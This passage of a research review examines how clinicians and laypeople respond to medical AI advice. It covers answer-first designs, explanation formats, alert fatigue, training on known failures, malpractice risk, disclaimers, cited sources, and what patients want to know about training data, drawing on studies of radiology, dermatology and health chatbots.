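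Those participants were laypeople. The studies of veterinary radiologists, sleep scorers and physicians can serve as partial replications with professionals, although they tested only the design in which users answer first. None showed that this design made professionals better at telling right advice from wrong. This may be because a radiologist examines the film anyway, whereas a layperson who sees an answer on the screen may never start on the problem.

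Many physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* said they preferred to complete their own assessment and then use the system's recommendation to question it. If they already work this way, requiring them to answer first would add little besides extra clicks.

A gentler approach is to give users something to compare before they accept the advice, such as the similar cases in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. In that experiment, 69 physicians each read 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four displays.

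| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis with optional heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with four similar cases | 69% | 27% |

The comparison images made no visible difference when the AI was wrong. Physicians made only about 69 decisions with wrong advice for each display, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. All four images illustrated the AI's suggestion, and none showed an alternative. Physicians were about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong.

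Hospitals could reserve the extra steps for decisions where an error would do the most harm. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about an urgent finding, or requiring a second radiologist's opinion. Both would protect patients from a radiologist's mistakes, but they make rejecting the AI's advice more work than accepting it. A tired radiologist could avoid the extra work by agreeing with the AI. Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the radiologist agreed, would remove that incentive.

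### What a few seconds per case cost

Suppose a radiologist reads 120 films a day at two minutes each, which takes four hours. Reading an explanation takes her seven seconds, about as much time as text explanations added in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. Entering a first answer takes five seconds. She and the AI disagree on 20 films.

| Design | Added time per day |
|---|---|
| She reads an explanation for every film | 14 minutes |
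| She reads explanations only when she disagrees with the AI | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| She enters a first answer for every film, and reads explanations only when she disagrees | 12 minutes 20 seconds |
| She waits ten seconds for the advice on every film | 20 minutes |

She needs fourteen minutes to read seven films. If the hospital doesn't shorten her list, she has to read each film about 6% faster to finish on time, and may then make more mistakes of her own.

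The last two designs could add much less time. A radiologist can examine the film during the ten-second wait, and if her first answer is a draft of the report she has to write anyway, entering it takes no extra time. That may be why answering first did not slow down the veterinary radiologists. However, their speed varied so much, from about one minute per film to over six, that the study could easily have missed a delay.

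Reading explanations only after disagreeing with the AI takes a radiologist little time, but it doesn't help her catch errors that she and the AI both make. If 12 of 120 outputs are wrong and she disagrees with nine of them, she won't see the explanations for the other three. A hospital could reduce this risk by also showing the explanation when the AI's confidence is low or the finding is urgent.

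### Unread explanations and alert fatigue

Users may not read the explanations they are shown. Spillner and colleagues asked members of the public to predict whether university students would drop out. The 283 participants included in the analysis gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Most were also shown an explanation as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who were shown this explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction.

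This result probably overstates how often people ignore explanations. The hidden instruction appeared on the easiest case, and everyone who saw it already agreed with the AI, so they had little reason to read further. Across all cases, participants spent about 46% less time on the final decision when the AI agreed with them. Users therefore seem to skip explanations mostly when the AI agrees with them, including when both are wrong and nobody else is likely to catch the error.

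Participants took 1.9 times as long with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text, although all three formats conveyed the same information. The median time for a final decision was still only 5.9 seconds.

Participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestions and 72.3% afterwards. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so they would have done as well by accepting every suggestion. Those who spent longer weren't more accurate, perhaps because they spent longer on harder cases. Reading time is therefore a useful measure of workload, but it doesn't show whether users are catching errors.

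A related problem is alert fatigue, where people see so many unhelpful warnings that they stop paying attention to them. The AI in the veterinary study raised between three and four flags per film, and nearly half were wrong. One radiologist complained that "it's an extra step to 'ignore' it", and others described searching for something that wasn't there. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found 13 studies that reported workflow problems such as too many clicks, pop-up alerts, and screens that users could not leave until they dealt with an alert.

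Clicking a compulsory pop-up doesn't show that the user read it. The pop-up also interrupts her, so she may lose her place in the image she is examining. A mark beside the relevant finding is less disruptive, and she can look at it when she reaches that part of the task. Pop-ups are easier to justify for rare, urgent warnings, such as when a nurse is about to give an unsafe dose.

Hiding details until users ask for them keeps the screen manageable, but it assumes that users know when they need them. In the experiment with similar cases, the heat map was optional, but the comparison images were always visible. Among physicians who reported low confidence in their answers, about 10% were right with the optional heat map and 30% with the images. The two displays also contained different information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of making details optional.

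A reasonable compromise is to always show the one fact most likely to reveal an error and let users click to see the rest. For a sepsis score, the always-visible fact might be "lactate 21", and a click would open the full list of contributing values.

### Training in known failures

Clinicians can check advice more quickly if they know where a system tends to fail, but most get little instruction. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,007 clinicians, of whom 89% had used AI for work in the past year but only 20% had received any formal training on it.

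In *"Hello AI"* (2019), Cai and colleagues asked 21 pathologists what they wanted to know before working with an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about its strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do best, and its general tendencies, such as whether it leans towards calling borderline tissue cancerous. A doctor might ask similar questions about a new colleague. A model label covers some of this information, but a short introduction can also show examples of each type of failure.

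Telling users how an AI behaves on particular kinds of input is probably more useful than a general warning that it makes mistakes. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that such descriptions helped people notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. The tasks included spotting fake reviews and classifying satellite images. For a chest X-ray tool, a description might be "often marks nipple shadows as nodules" or "misses nodules behind the heart".

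Suppose such descriptions cover 40% of a tool's errors and raise the catch rate for those errors from 50% to 80%. If the catch rate for other errors stays at 50%, the overall rate rises from 50% to 62%. The gain would disappear if radiologists checked less carefully for other errors and caught only 30% of them. Trainers should therefore tell radiologists how many of the tool's errors fit none of the descriptions.

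Practice cases can show users what each failure looks like. Gaube and colleagues propose a calibration phase in which clinicians work through selected cases that show the system's strengths and weaknesses, though they say the details are an open question. In a sensible session, the trainee would judge the advice, learn immediately whether it was right, and see what she could have noticed. The session would also need plenty of correct advice, including on cases that resemble a known failure, such as a real nodule close to the nipple. Otherwise she might learn to dismiss every mark in that area.

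A general course on AI is unlikely to be enough. In the ChatGPT trial described earlier, flawed suggestions led to worse reasoning than correct ones even though every physician had taken one. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

A single session is also a poor guide to how people will use a system later. The two groups of veterinary radiologists differed by less than 10 percentage points in how often they found the AI useful on the first five films, but by as much as 30 points on the last five. What users learn in training can also go out of date, because an update may fix the AI's errors on nipple shadows and introduce a new fault. Hospitals could measure how long the effects of training last by repeating a short set of test cases after a few months and after every update, then comparing how often users catch each type of error.

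### Why outcomes may not teach clinicians

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, tested whether clinicians learn a system's faults from what happens to their patients, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. In the first, 105 physicians each treated 60 fictional patients with the same invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered.

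Whatever the label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct effectiveness rating was therefore 50 for both groups on the study's scale from 0 to 100.

| AI label | Patients treated | Recoveries a physician would see | Average effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 89% | about 65% | 69.5 |
| Less sensitive | 56% | about 48% | 51.0 |

The recovery figures suggest why the physicians missed the error. They gave the drug more often to patients labelled highly sensitive, so more of those patients recovered, which made the label look right. To discover the mistake, the physicians would have had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group. But each physician left, on average, only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few to learn much from.

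The wrong label also led each physician to withhold an effective drug from about 13 patients labelled less sensitive, and about five fewer of these patients recovered than in the other group.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, but the physicians still generally trusted the labels and failed to realise this. When doctors give a drug often and many patients recover anyway, they can easily credit the drug with the recoveries. The researchers had previously found similar mistakes among members of the public.

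In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or had a more positive attitude to AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more, so persuading doctors to be more sceptical of AI may not solve the problem. The experiment was artificial, since in practice a doctor would have more information about each patient than a label. But it also made the task easier, because the physicians learned every outcome immediately. In practice, a missed cancer may come to light a year later at another hospital.

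Learning on the job is especially difficult when the AI's output determines who gets tested. If doctors order biopsies only for patients the system flags, they will discover its false alarms but few of its missed cancers. A hospital can correct for this by following up a random sample of unflagged patients and reporting the results to the staff who use the tool. It should also compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, separately for each AI label, because no individual doctor sees enough cases to do this reliably.

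### The legal risk of overruling AI

Fear of a lawsuit may discourage a doctor from acting on an AI error she has recognised. Research with simulated juries suggests that physicians who reject AI recommendations could face a higher risk of losing malpractice cases, according to a November 2026 Axios report relayed by Das in *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials*.

*Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, from Relias Media, describes an older experiment with 2,000 US adults that fits this. Participants read about a physician who followed or rejected an AI's recommended drug dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged physicians who followed it more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they did not judge physicians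 more favourably for rejecting it.

Mock jurors' opinions are only a rough guide to real verdicts, since a real jury hears expert witnesses and lawyers for both sides. But doctors may respond to the perceived risk whether or not it is accurate. Suppose a doctor expects to lose twice as much if a patient is harmed after she overrules the AI as she would if the patient is harmed after she follows it. If wrongly overruling the AI and wrongly following it are equally likely to harm the patient, she protects herself best by overruling it only when she thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong. She would therefore follow advice that she thought had a 60% chance of being wrong.

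Software that records a first answer could add to this pressure. If a radiologist enters "nodule", changes her report after seeing the AI's "Normal", and the nodule turns out to be cancer, the record will show that she found it and then dismissed it. If she keeps her answer and is wrong, the record will show that she ignored a warning. Documenting her reasons could protect her in court, but only if she has time to write them properly.

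To reduce this risk, the American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 of seeking legal protection for physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also says that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The policy doesn't change the law, so hospitals that want staff to challenge AI advice will have to say so in their own policies and support the doctors who do.

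## What helps patients and other lay users

Unlike doctors, most patients have no diagnosis of their own to compare with an AI's, and many consult AI with no clinician present. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information in the past year.

### Laypeople judging moles

The most detailed comparison of explanations for laypeople and doctors comes from two dermatology experiments. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, describes both, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published paper from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the two main effects for laypeople as about 13% and 21%. These figures match those in the preprint,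 which gives the effects to one decimal place.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They had read a short guide to the warning signs and practised on two examples. The AI was wrong about two of the 12 photographs. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the AI's prediction with a confidence score, a heat map, three similar images, or written reasons from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images.

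| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Change over all images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Participants' average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, though they would have scored 83.3% by copying every AI answer. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

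When right and wrong advice are considered separately, it is uncertain whether written reasons had a different effect from the bare prediction (p = 0.18 for right advice and p = 0.11 for wrong advice). There is stronger evidence that written reasons widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice (p = 0.03).

### When written reasons stop paying off

Whether written reasons raise average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the share of its outputs that are right, the expected changes in accuracy are:

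Written reasons: 13.4a − 21.1(1 − a)

Bare prediction: 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a)

At the study's AI accuracy of 83.3%, written reasons add a net 7.7 points (11.2 gained when the AI is right minus 3.5 lost when it is wrong), and the bare prediction adds about 4.7 (7.2 minus 2.4). If the effects of right and wrong AI answers stay the same, the two are equal at an AI accuracy of about 57.5%, and the bare prediction does better below that.

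At that break-even point, both displays leave people about 1.3 points less accurate than they would be without AI. The AI has to be right about 61% of the time for written reasons to help, and about 63% of the time for the bare prediction to help. So, judged by average accuracy alone, any AI accurate enough to help the public is better shown with reasons.

The estimate is rough, partly because the 2.9-point advantage of written reasons at the study's AI accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The effects would probably also change with a poor system, because people might follow it less once they noticed its mistakes.

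Average accuracy also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm. Across 1,000 photographs at 83.3% AI accuracy, users would give about 40 more correct answers with written reasons than with the prediction alone where the AI was right, and about 11 fewer where it was wrong. If most of the 40 were for harmless moles and most of the 11 were for melanomas, the written reasons would do more harm than good.

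### Higher accuracy without better judgement

There were only two possible answers, so lower accuracy on the AI's mistakes means that people avoided a smaller share of them. This drop in accuracy was largest with written reasons. The four displays rank in the same order in both columns of the table, so the more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. One would expect this if the displays differed only in how strongly they persuaded people to agree with the AI.

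A signal detection analysis supports this reading. It uses d′, a measure of how well participants told the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones. If their unaided accuracy was 69.7% both on photographs the AI got right and on those it got wrong, then with written reasons they would have agreed with 83.1% of right outputs and 51.4% of wrong ones, a d′ of 0.92. With the bare prediction, they would have agreed with 78.3% and 44.9%, a d′ of 0.91. The d′ would have been 0.92 with heat maps and 0.93 with similar images. Participants' unaided answers would have matched 69.7% of right outputs and 30.3% of wrong ones, a d′ of 1.03, so no display would have improved on what people could do alone. The four displays are still almost equal if unaided accuracy on the AI's mistakes was only 55%.

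One of the AI's errors suggests why the text was persuasive. The AI had classified an unusual-looking but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". That may well be accurate, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. A participant who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign would have seen it confirmed. The text could have reflected the classifier's reasoning only by luck, because the researchers had asked GPT-4V only to justify a diagnosis that the separate classifier had made.

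Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants gained roughly 9 to 12 points more from text than from heat maps or similar images. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, they did 12 points worse with text than with heat maps. Kayser and colleagues found a matching result with chest X-rays.

Some of GPT-4V's persuasiveness may come from its instructions. The researchers told it to give short reasons and added "Don't say anything else", which they acknowledge may have made it sound confident. A chatbot that also mentioned uncertainty or alternatives might mislead fewer people.

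Xu and colleagues suggest that similar images may suit the public better because they encourage active comparison. Their results provide little support for this, since similar images caused the second-largest loss when the AI was wrong. Every image shown had the same label as the AI's prediction, so when the AI predicted melanoma, people saw three melanomas and no harmless moles.

### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

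The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin disease, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Their first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of images without AI and 21.5 percentage points more with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most, which could be chance. Zewe reports in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians "caught AI errors".

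The results don't establish that, because the physicians had so little accuracy to lose. Laypeople with written reasons lost 21.1 points from about 70%, or roughly 30% of their correct answers. Physicians' accuracy without AI was only 11.5%, so the same proportional loss would have been only 3.5 points. They made about 380 decisions with wrong advice, of which only about 44 would have been right without AI. That is about 11 correct answers for each of the four displays, and a 30% loss would be three answers, which an experiment this size could hardly detect.

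Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician takes the AI's advice and switches from one wrong diagnosis to another, such as from "psoriasis" to "eczema" for a patient with Lyme disease. To measure the catch rate, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

General caution may explain some of the apparent resistance. With AI, physicians' first diagnosis was right for about 33% of images. When the AI was right, physicians listed its diagnosis first at most about 42% of the time, even assuming that all their correct first diagnoses came from the AI. They often listed it lower, since the right disease was among their three answers for about 60% of images.

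Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Comparing students with physicians is a fairer test of expertise than comparing physicians with laypeople, who had a different and easier task. The researchers called participants deferential if they answered correctly only on images the AI got right. After adjustment for other factors, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.04).

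That definition mixes deference with lack of knowledge. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly would still miss both images the AI got wrong 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople were less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8% against 72.5%), because people who are worse at the task are more likely to miss both images on their own.

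Written reasons did seem to help physicians recognize when they might be wrong, which is when they can refer the patient to a dermatologist. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. But written reasons raised physicians' accuracy the least of the four displays, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the bare prediction, although that difference could be due to chance.

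### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Some answered first, then saw the output and could revise. Others saw it from the start, then reconsidered their answers with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ reliably between the two orders. The gap was 0.5 points among laypeople and 2.0 among physicians.

More participants counted as deferential when the AI's advice came first. Among laypeople, the average increase was 8.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in those who saw written reasons. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice, and it is evidence against the claim that expertise protects them. However, the 153 physicians were split among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to three or four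 people.

The groups were small and their final accuracy was equal, so the preprint overstates the results when it calls them "clear evidence" for asking users to answer first. Still, answering first takes only a few seconds for someone checking a single mole, and she will at least know whether the AI has changed her mind.

### Whether people notice wrong chatbot answers

People seem to catch AI errors better in general health advice than with photographs of moles. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The chatbot's advice was accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five, and participants rated whether the advice in each was accurate.

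| Wrong advice about | Judged inaccurate | Neutral | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |

Overall, participants judged wrong advice inaccurate 58% of the time and right advice inaccurate 14% of the time. If neutral ratings count as acceptance, d′ is about 1.3, higher than in the mole experiment. But some errors were easy to spot. The wrong advice about heartburn was that it is never dangerous, so "just ignore it." The wrong advice about the headache was that it was probably caused by eye strain or dehydration. This sounds much more reasonable, and over a third of participants believed it.

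These figures probably overstate how many errors people would catch at home. Asking people whether advice is accurate prompts them to check it, which they might not otherwise do. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician confirm their decisions.

Participants' age, health literacy and previous use of chatbots did not reliably predict how much they trusted the advice. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted chatbots more or were more familiar with them did worse when the answer was wrong, while those with more digital literacy did better. People with more trust did better when the chatbot was right.

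Besides missing a model's errors, people can fail to benefit from a model that is able to answer correctly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios with one of three older language models or with any source they chose. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who chose their own source. Working alone, the models chose the right next step, such as seeking urgent care, in only 56.3% of cases.

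Patients can check better than any doctor whether a chatbot has the facts of their situation right. If the answer begins "You are 45, take no regular medicines and have had this pain for two days", a patient who takes a blood thinner can see the mistake at once. None of these experiments tested such a summary, but patients could check it without medical training. It could also prompt them to add relevant details they left out.

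### Disclaimers and risk warnings

Many chatbots carry a short notice that AI can make mistakes. In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, between 50% and 89% of participants, depending on the scenario, said they would seek a second opinion after advice with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% after advice without one. The survey can't show whether disclaimers help people catch errors, because only one of the five wrong answers, the heartburn advice, had a disclaimer, and most people would probably have rejected that advice anyway.

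Longer warnings reduce trust. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards describing the risks of language models. Some cards described general risks and others described risks specific to health questions, and some participants also read why the models make mistakes. Those who saw the cards had to wait five seconds on each one before rating how important it was and saying whether they already knew it.

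The cards reduced trust in language models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. If trust ratings follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of the people who saw the cards trusted the models less than the average person who saw only the disclaimer. Health-specific cards reduced trust further. The cards did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on AI, though confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who enjoyed analytical thinking less.

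Without the cards, trust in language models was highest among the people who understood them least. The cards reduced trust more in this group, which suggests they affected the people who needed them. However, the researchers didn't test whether the cards led anyone to reject more wrong answers or to be more selective about which answers they rejected. Every group also saw a disclaimer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the standard notice has any effect.

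A warning tied to the symptom could be more useful than one about AI. Denecke and Gabarron recommend pairing disclaimers with a clear action, such as calling emergency services for chest pain. The patient would then know a safe thing to do even if she couldn't tell whether the rest of the answer was right.

### Stated uncertainty, sources and clinician review

In the chatbot survey, cautious wording did not clearly help participants spot errors. Whether the wording was firm or tentative, they rated how confident the chatbot sounded at 4.8 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale when its advice was right and 3.9 to 4.3 when it was wrong. They may have been rating how believable the advice was. The two wrong answers in tentative wording were each judged inaccurate by 42% of participants, compared with 58% to 77% for the three in firm wording. The topics differed, so wording may not explain the gap, but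 a tentative statement such as "it's probably just eye strain" is harder to call false than a firm one such as "ignore it". In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues described earlier, no display of uncertainty, including numerical scores, helped laypeople tell right answers from wrong ones.

Cited sources can increase users' belief in wrong answers as well as right ones. The clearest figures come from a study of physicians, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). The physicians answered questions alone, then with a language model, and rated whether each source the model cited supported its answer.

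| | No source judged supportive | At least one source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 92% | 35% |

When physicians judged a source supportive, they switched to the AI's answer in 65% of the cases where switching was a mistake, compared with 8% when they did not. They also appear to have been worse at telling when to switch, with a d′ of about 0.35 instead of 0.99. The sources may not have caused all of this, because physicians who already believed an answer may have been more inclined to see support for it. Patients usually know less about medical research, so they are unlikely to judge sources better.

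Advice from clinicians can be more accurate than advice from AI, but people may still not know what to do next. In a *JAMA Dermatology* trial described in a news report (Lutton, 2026), people tried to name skin conditions from photographs. They were right 7.9% of the time with ordinary web searches, 22.8% with AI predictions, and 36.2% with predictions from a panel of dermatologists, shown through a similar interface. The AI did not improve people's understanding of the next steps for care.

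That trial tested advice from dermatologists, not AI text that a clinician had checked. A label such as "reviewed by a doctor" could make patients less watchful, but physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed most of the faulty AI-drafted replies they reviewed.

### What patients want to know about training data

There is little evidence on what patients want, and most of it is indirect. Denecke and Gabarron invited participants to explain what made them trust or distrust each answer, and used two language models to group the comments. Participants wanted chatbots to state their limits, ask follow-up questions, link to reliable sources and say when to see a doctor. Some raised concerns about algorithmic bias. Nobody asked participants specifically about training data, and no person checked how the models grouped the comments.

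The preference for data-centric explanations in the diabetes dashboard study described earlier is more relevant to the question. It suggests that some patients would value knowing how they compare with the people in a dataset, whether or not this helps them notice a wrong prediction.

Telling patients how many people like them were in the training data can mislead them about how well an AI will work for them. Xu and colleagues' mole classifier had an accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, of 83.1% on dark skin and 85.2% on light skin, even though only 13% of the training images with expert skin-tone labels showed dark skin. A patient with dark skin who knew only the 13% figure might expect the classifier to work badly for her. A standard training method left a gap of 9.1 points with the same data. With the AI's help, the gap in laypeople's accuracy between light and dark skin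 also shrank, from about 3.3 points to 1.7, but that change could be due to chance (p = 0.36).

Performance for the patient's own group is therefore more informative than the group's share of the data. It is also easier to present to a patient than to a doctor, because a patient needs only one line of the table. An app could say "wrong for about 17 in 100 photographs of skin like yours", or "not tested on anyone under 18". The second message gives a parent a clear reason to ignore the result and ask a doctor.
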